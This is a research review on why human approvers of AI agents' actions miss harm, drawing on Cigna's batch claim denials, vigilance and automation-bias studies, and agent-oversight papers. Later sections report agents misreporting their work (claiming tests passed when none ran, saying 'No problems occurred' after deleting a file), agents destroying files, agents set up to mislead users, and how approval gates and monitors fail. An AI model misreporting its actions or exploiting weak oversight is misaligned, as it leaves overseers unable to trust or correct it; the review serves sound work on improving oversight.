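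Human review is also patchy in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. Only about 50% of the latter group's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't account for the whole gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Neither result shows that reviewers lacked time, since maintainers may skip a review because a change looks trivial or they trust the person who sent it.

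### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers at He's company ran out of time as the work grew, but former employees of the American health insurer Cigna described a process that never gave doctors time to review each case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with the conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. According to a doctor who used to work there, signing a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

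The 1.2-second figure comes from internal documents that the reporters saw, and it fits the other numbers they published. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's denials would take an hour, compared with 75 hours at the 90 seconds assumed for the engineer. Since the doctors signed in batches, the figure is presumably total time divided by the number of claims, so they may not have looked at any single claim for that long.

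Cigna disputes the account and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement after patients sued, Cigna (2023) said that the process, called PxDx, used software that matched codes and was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and reviews claims only after the patient has been treated. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that contains the 1.2-second figure but gave no figure of its own.

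Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm was done, because a mistaken denial here could leave someone with a bill but didn't stop them getting treatment. It is less relevant to the complaint about time, because a doctor who signs off on software's output in a second isn't reviewing it, whether the software is a language model or a lookup table.

Appeals, like reverts, reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after he had the test, an independent reviewer decided that it was medically necessary.

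Cigna also set a pace for reviews that did involve opening a file. Another ProPublica and Capitol Forum article describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) threw out part of the lawsuit. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because Cigna had evidence that their insurance claims never went through it, and they had none to the contrary. But Judge Dale Drozd let others pursue the allegation that Cigna had broken its duty to follow their health plans, which required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.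 He rejected the argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported.

That ruling considered only what the patients had alleged. When the two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on August 24, the court had yet to decide whether Cigna did anything unlawful. The two sides said they had nearly finished exchanging documents, and they proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could go ahead on behalf of a larger group of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

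### Hiring more approvers

The obvious way to allow more time for each decision is to hire more reviewers. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient. Reviewing 300,000 denials at four minutes each takes 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 62 doctors, compared with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

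Adding approvers fixes the queue. If two people share the 38 requests an hour from the earlier example, the mean delay falls from 30 minutes to just under two, without shortening the reviews. The company with the operations agent could divide its 200 daily proposals among ten engineers. Each would review 20, which is below the capacity of 25 in Turan's example and would take half an hour at the full 90 seconds per proposal.

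The reviews would still take five hours of paid work a day, or 1,250 hours a year. Even if the engineers caught all 50 harmful actions, that would be 25 hours of review for each one. That much time may be justified if the action would have destroyed a customer database, but not if it would have lost a log file. Review time also grows with every agent the company adds, and hiring people usually takes longer than starting agents. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its number of reviewers by half, but their load still doubled.

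A new approver who didn't set the agent's task may also have to spend part of the 90 seconds finding out what it was. Dividing the proposals among ten engineers leaves harmful ones just as rare, at one in 1,000, and each engineer now sees about five a year instead of 50. If the engineers caught 17% of them, the rate Anthropic measured early in a session, they would stop only 8 or 9 of the 50 harmful actions and spend roughly 150 hours on review for each one stopped.

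## Why attention fails even when there is time

Extra time helps only if approvers use it to look closely, and most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early in a session. This is usually called approval fatigue, but it could have at least four different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Approvers may stop noticing prompts after seeing many of them (habituation). They may look less carefully because harm is rare. They may go along with the agent despite signs that it is wrong (automation bias). Or they may no longer know the work, or its current state, well enough to judge.

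### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly, starts almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures.

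Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied the effect outside the scanner in *Tuning out security warnings*. For three weeks, people saw warnings about permissions as they installed apps on their own mobile devices, and by the end they heeded the warnings much less often. Others, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, also grew less careful, but more slowly, and their adherence was still high at the end. In a five-day laboratory study by the same team, attention to warnings recovered at least partly between workdays.

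Designers can therefore reduce habituation by sending fewer prompts, varying how they look and giving approvers breaks. These changes make approvers more likely to read the prompt, but someone who reads `npm test` carefully still can't see the script it runs. It is also unclear how long varying the prompts' appearance would hold the attention of an engineer who answers 200 of them a day.

Fatigue within a session explains little of why testers in Anthropic's experiment missed dangerous commands, because they already missed about 83% of them early on.

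The testers may have arrived already habituated. They were professionals who had probably clicked through many such prompts, and the brain scans suggest that even the second prompt of a session gets less attention than the first. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) adds some support. Before a study of how users give agents permission, only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. If approvers arrive with this habit, a shorter session or a new approver won't help much.

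The other reply is that the testers had nothing at stake. Repeating the experiment on people's own projects would help settle this. Both replies may be partly right, but tiredness during the session is not the main cause in either.

### When harm is rare

People who are fresh and trying hard also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also reports that they missed 16% when 10% of the pictures contained a target.

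Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff | Missed with a chance to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
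| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% (Fleck and Mitroff) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many searchers had seen the tool but had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the key too soon. If approvers make the same slip, delaying each approved command by a few seconds, with a button to cancel it, would prevent some harm. But a harmful command is harder to recognise than a tool such as a hammer, and the delay would help only approvers who had recognised the danger.

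Other researchers have found the effect harder to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and filming them while they searched. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

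The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where, unlike in daily practice, half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in daily work than in that session. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, found no significant effect.

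The closest evidence for harm as rare as in the running example comes from an airport screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had other illegal items to find, so the result is mainly about rare kinds of danger. An approver who reliably stops a familiar destructive command may still miss a kind of harm that almost never comes up.

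### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

Part of the rarity effect would remain even if approvers never got bored, because a suspicious sign means less when harm is rare. Let *L* be the strength of the evidence: how many times likelier the approver would be to see these signs if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the action is harmful are then *L* × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. If *F* is the cost of refusing a harmless action and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one, refusing is the cheaper choice when

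$$L > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{F}{M}$$

If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, the odds are 999 to 1 that a given action is harmless. Suppose that approving a harmful action is 50 times as bad for the approver as refusing a harmless one. The approver then gains by refusing only if the evidence is at least about 20 times as likely to appear when an action is harmful as when it is harmless.

Suppose the engineer can tell only whether a command touches the production database, which 90% of harmful proposals do and 9% of harmless ones do. Harmful proposals are then 10 times as likely to touch it, but a command that does so still has only about a 1% chance of being harmful, because so few proposals are harmful. An engineer who considers only the consequences for themselves approves it. If a miss costs the company 1,000 times as much as a false refusal, the company would want every such command refused.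 The table shows a year's costs, with one false refusal as the unit.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Harmless proposals refused | Cost to the engineer | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Refuse whatever touches the database | 5 | About 4,500 | About 4,750 | About 9,500 |

Refusing would nearly double the engineer's costs but cut the company's by four fifths. So approving almost automatically can be reasonable for the approver but bad for everyone else, if others bear most of the harm when a bad action gets approved.

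This doesn't excuse approving a plainly destructive command, which could easily clear a threshold of 20 to 1. But the approver has to read the command first, and careful review takes 25 hours for each harmful action that comes up. If a miss would cause the engineer less trouble than that, they are better off, by their own reckoning, not looking. Anthropic's testers had little or nothing to lose, so they had even less reason to look.

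Penalizing approvers more for misses, or rewarding them more for catches, should lower their threshold for rejecting a command. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, although rarity still had the stronger effect. It would also help if the prompt showed information that distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

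Planting targets to make them more common is another remedy. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of the pictures. Adding 50 planted targets, or a short block of pictures in which half had targets, with feedback after each, improved detection of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When the students searched for two letters, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Planted deletions might therefore help an engineer spot deletions but not a leak of customers' data. To make one proposal in ten harmful, the operations agent's designer would have to plant about 22 a day, which would take more than half an hour to review carefully. Planting can also raise false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this happened in an earlier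 series of experiments, where only one of seven remedies worked, which was bursts of common targets with feedback.

### Trusting the agent's suggestion

Automation bias is a separate problem because it can mislead people even when errors are common and each case is new. The person starts from the machine's answer, or uses it in place of their own, and gives too little weight to what they can see for themselves.

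Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
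|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. A smaller study in Sánchez's review compared ten breast-screening readers with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The absence of a prompt was enough to mislead them, and an approver could make the same mistake when an approval request carries no warning.

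It is sensible to defer somewhat to an agent that is nearly always right. Deference becomes a bias when the approver overlooks evidence that they would have acted on without the agent's suggestion. People show the same bias toward human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice made doctors less accurate by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

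The most direct remedy for this is to have people form a view before they see the machine's suggestion. An engineer could list the servers a task should affect, then compare the list with the agent's plan. Nobody could do this 200 times a day, but it is feasible for a few important decisions. Adding an explanation to the suggestion is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

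### Bainbridge's irony

An approver can be alert, unbiased and well paid for catching harm, and still not know enough to recognise it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself tends to create this problem in industrial plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator watches it and takes over if something goes wrong.

Designers automate because operators seem unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators then practise less, so their physical skills decay and they recall knowledge less easily. Yet trouble in the plant calls for unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running the process manually, as later operators would not.

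She separated this slow loss of skill from a lack of current knowledge, which can affect an expert on any given day. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no such preparation, and neither does an engineer who receives a prompt after an agent has worked alone for an hour.

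It is hard for operators to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed it because it decides better or faster than they do. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing "yes" to approve an action takes even less attention than keeping a log.

Approval gates avoid one of the problems Bainbridge described, because the agent waits while the approver thinks, whereas a chemical process keeps changing. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But approvers can use the extra time this way only if they still have the skill and can find out what the agent has been doing.

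### When careless approvals become training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of an agent have to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of activity and judge each request as an expert would. The paper argues that as users hand over more of the work, they lose the knowledge and critical habits they need to judge requests.

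Poor approval could also change the agent itself. Developers often train models on human feedback, and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If a tired approver accepts a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as success, training favours more plans like it, with confident summaries and details that are easy to skim. Those plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next approvals carry even less information. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval that no longer means someone checked.

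In the running example, the engineer's answers could be a poor training signal. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the engineer approves 43 of the year's 50 harmful actions, and training would count all 43 as successes. If the engineer also refuses 3% of the harmless proposals, that adds about 1,500 refusals, so fewer than 1 refusal in 200 involves a harmful action. An agent trained on these answers would learn a lot about the engineer's preferences but very little about which actions are dangerous.

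Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Their argument relies partly on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree, because users prefer and trust more sycophantic models. The loop also requires developers to measure success by approvals without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

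Some permission systems use a person's past answers, without any retraining, to predict what they would allow next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. A system that treats those approvals as signs of trust would ask a person who approves for these reasons even less often.

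### How good is the evidence of skill loss?

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study of skill loss, from four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths and in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

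That is a large drop in something that matters to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

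A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

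The trial doesn't rule out a loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. The AI also hadn't improved their detection while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 people in the final sample), participants who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications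 solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the type of use may not have caused this difference.

The session took about 15 minutes, so it can't show that anyone lost a lasting skill. Some participants may have lost motivation once the help was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In the other, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week.

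These studies measure how well people do a task themselves. Checking someone else's work is a different skill, and there is less evidence about it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of people who checked claims with AI help over several weeks. From week to week, they didn't get detectably better at judging claims before each session's help, and they got worse at judging new claims immediately after it. This task is closer to an approver's job, although approvers judge commands rather than claims.

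None of these studies tests whether months of approving an agent's actions make an engineer worse at recognising a dangerous one, so Mitchell and colleagues' slogan remains a plausible hypothesis. The lack of current knowledge that Bainbridge described is easier to accept, because even an approver who has lost no skill can lack that knowledge if the agent has done a lot since they last looked.

### Do warnings and training help?

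Telling people to be careful has not worked well. Fleck and Mitroff warned their searchers that targets would be rare and told them to resist answering "no" automatically, but those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Wolfe wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents with agents were more likely than others to report approving actions without close review.

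General training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course didn't make them immune, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

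Practising the work itself has a stronger justification. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want users to do their underlying task regularly without AI. The engineer in the running example might make some server changes alone and rehearse failures on a copy of the system. This wouldn't stop habituation or change how rarely harm occurs, but it would preserve some of the knowledge needed to recognise a bad command. Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses.

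She also expected that people would need more training as the automation improved, because live work would give them less practice. If a developer made the operations agent ten times safer, the engineer would see about five harmful proposals a year instead of 50, or one every ten working weeks.

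## What the approver cannot see or judge

An alert, skilled engineer who is in no hurry can still approve a harmful command if nothing they can see or know shows that it is harmful. When the agent or designer knows something the approver doesn't, the gap matters for a single decision only if the missing fact would change the approver's answer. For example, the approver doesn't need a list of the temporary files that a test run creates.

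The gap takes four main forms, and one proposal can combine several of them.

1. *The command hides its effect.* A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it permits whatever the script contains.

2. *The danger lies in a fact that the prompt doesn't show.* Uploading code to a private repository, an online project store that only colleagues can open, is routine. The same upload to a public repository is a leak. If the prompt shows only the upload command, the approver can't tell which one this is.

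3. *The only account comes from the agent.* Someone deciding whether to accept finished work may have nothing to go on except the agent's own summary of what it did.

4. *The approver lacks the expertise.* A database administrator would see that a command erases a table. A sales manager looking at the same command might not, although everything they need is on the screen.

### When harmful and harmless look the same

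Suppose that a group of proposals all look the same to the approver, and that *h* of them are harmful and *k* are harmless. The approver has no basis for treating them differently. If they refuse a share *r* of the group, they stop *rh* harmful actions on average and block *rk* harmless ones. The number of harmless actions they block for each harmful one they stop is

$$\frac{rk}{rh} = \frac{k}{h}$$

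More time, better pay or stricter instructions may change *r*, the share of actions the approver refuses, but the number of false refusals for each correct one stays the same because *r* cancels out.

In the running example, suppose the operations agent runs one deployment script 20 times a day, or 5,000 times a year, and the approval prompt is always the same. In 30 of those runs, a change to the script has made it harmful. Because the prompt doesn't distinguish these runs from the rest, an engineer would have to refuse about 166 harmless runs for each harmful one stopped. An engineer who refuses no harmless actions can therefore catch at most the other 20 of the year's 50 harmful actions, or 40%.

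As assumed earlier, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false refusal for the engineer and 1,000 times as bad for the company, so the engineer would approve every run of the script, while the company would want every run refused. If the best answer is the same every time, asking a person to approve each run adds nothing. The designer could ban the script instead and spare the engineer 5,000 prompts.

Extra time does help if the engineer uses it to open the script. They are then deciding from different information.

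Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested approvers on pairs of tasks that looked alike. One of their illustrations is `make clean && make`, a common way to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only the old build files, or the source code as well. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a coding agent runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

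The approvers were language models, so boredom and tiredness can't explain the results. The table shows how one model did with different information.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue with the agent | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
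| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

With the dialogue, the model prevented a good deal of harm, perhaps because agents sometimes read a script before running it. But it still blocked about three in five of the harmless twins, even when it also had a prediction of what the command would do. It stopped blocking them only when it saw what the command had actually done. To show it this, the system ran each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network connection, and discarded the result if the model refused.

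Claude Code's automated reviewer had the same difficulty and let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a check of observed effects, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the figure fell to 6.9%.

The study didn't test human approvers, who might misread or ignore a list of effects. The harm in its tasks was a missing or altered file, which is the kind of harm such a list shows best. A trial run can't safely show what an email would do once it reached a customer, and a tool may behave differently when it runs again. Even a full view of one command may not reveal harm that an agent spreads over several approved steps.

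### Two tests

When an approver misses a harmful action, the designer needs to know whether the approver lacked time or context, because the remedies differ. It helps to ask whether the approver would have caught the action given unlimited time with the same screen, and whether an expert would have caught it using that screen.

| Would unlimited time help? | Would an expert do better? | What was missing |
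|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Time or attention |
| No | Yes | Expertise |
| No | No | Context |

A designer could run both tests with planted pairs like those of Wu, Chen and colleagues. The designer should measure how much more often people refuse the harmful version than the harmless one, since someone who just becomes more suspicious will refuse more of both. In the unlimited-time test, people shouldn't be able to open other files, because they could use the time to find more context. If extra time helps only when they can open other files, the facts exist but take too long to find, and the designer can put them in the prompt.

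*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out signs of trouble from everything else they see. It lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the reasons people miss those signs. The two tests help to separate these causes.

Some results from earlier sections fit one row of the table better than the others. Most of the misses by the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study look like failures of attention or automation bias. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study seem to have lacked context, and the beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' small study probably lacked expertise. None of these studies ran both tests on the same approvers.

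### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contains the best count of uninformative prompts in real use. It draws on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The paper excludes cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

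The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information, and some reports fell into both groups. The `setup.py` prompt described above comes from one of the 31. Other prompts showed more than most people could follow. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it asked the user to approve a line of code that combined a check, an error message, the edit and a search.

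Switched-off prompts therefore turned up more than twice as often as uninformative ones. Lack of context still matters, because it can lead users to switch prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that users do this partly because the prompts are so frequent and contain so little information. People are also less likely to report damage they never discover, so a collection of reports would rarely include a script that quietly copied a password. Among the reports that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately and 8% remained unaware of it. Security researchers supplied the cases in which users remained unaware.

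The counts in the reports also can't show how dangerous an uninformative prompt is, because nobody knows how many such prompts users approved without any damage.

The agent often had no more information than the approver, so the term "information asymmetry" can mislead here. In reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Asking such an agent whether a command was safe wouldn't have helped, but a designer could have collected the information from the operating system, which carries out every deletion.

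### The agent's own account

A coding agent usually writes a short report when it finishes a task. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the software's logs of what the agents had done. They used 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects, about 83% of them in Claude Code.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name each action's broad type, such as reading or writing a file. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's work as in other sessions, so a thin report does not indicate that something went wrong.

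Some of these omissions are harmless. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and few people would want to read about every file the agent opened. An omission matters when the action left out did harm, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

A second finding, more worrying for approvers, is that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it did. When agents followed their plans, the reports resembled the logs. A developer who approved a plan and then reads a report that matches it has little reason to open the log, although this is when the log would be most useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared sequences of broad action types, so a report could resemble the plan without containing a false sentence.

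They also give examples of claims that the logs don't support. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had run none. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no upload. They tried to measure how common such claims are, but drew no conclusion from the figure because the judgements of the model they used agreed poorly with human judgements.

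Users seem to know that agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of 115 software practitioners doubted that agents take the actions they claim to, yet 73% thought they fully understood what their agents did. The interviews suggest that both can be true because people felt confident about output they could inspect but much less confident about what they couldn't see, especially when one agent handed work to several others.

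In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit posts. About a tenth were about agents misreporting their own actions. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of different failures, and the ones users rated most severe tended to be those they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure what people would catch, but they are a reason to doubt that serious failures will reliably attract an approver's attention.

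### Why expertise may not be enough

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents set up to mislead them on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or reviewing code. When participants got only a general notice at the start, 8.6% said afterwards that they had noticed something unusual, including those who answered "unsure", and only 2.7% correctly identified what was wrong. Even when an alert interrupted the task, only 25% noticed anything unusual.

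People with advanced technical expertise did no better than the rest. In the group with only the general notice, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts applying their knowledge to the agent's output while trusting the process that produced it. A programmer who checks an agent's code line by line and finds it sound still has only weak evidence about what else the agent did, such as which files it read or where it sent them.

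*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Li and colleagues selected people for technical knowledge, which doesn't guarantee skill at judging an agent's conduct. A company that makes its best engineer the approver may have the same problem.

Even domain expertise can be narrow. An engineer who has run servers for 20 years may not know what a particular script does on a particular server. In their survey of developers, Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

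### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

If a prompt or summary shows too little, the obvious remedy is to show the approver what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this remedy, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps, with screenshots and summaries.

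In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. They and the agent got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, a recipe search in 5 of 10, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in 10 of 12. The record of the agent's actions was long and repetitive, and people missed small errors that changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the users noticed. In the pizza task, one user read in the record that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

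The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed. Asking a person should work best in cases like this, where the user knows a fact that the agent lacks. It failed because most users didn't realise that the agent had made the assumption.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The list took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others.

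People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly. People using the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, found the smallest share of errors.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full record, added highlights and links between them, and compared this interface with the standard record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

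| | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% only because people rejected a correct answer twice with the standard record and never with the new interface.

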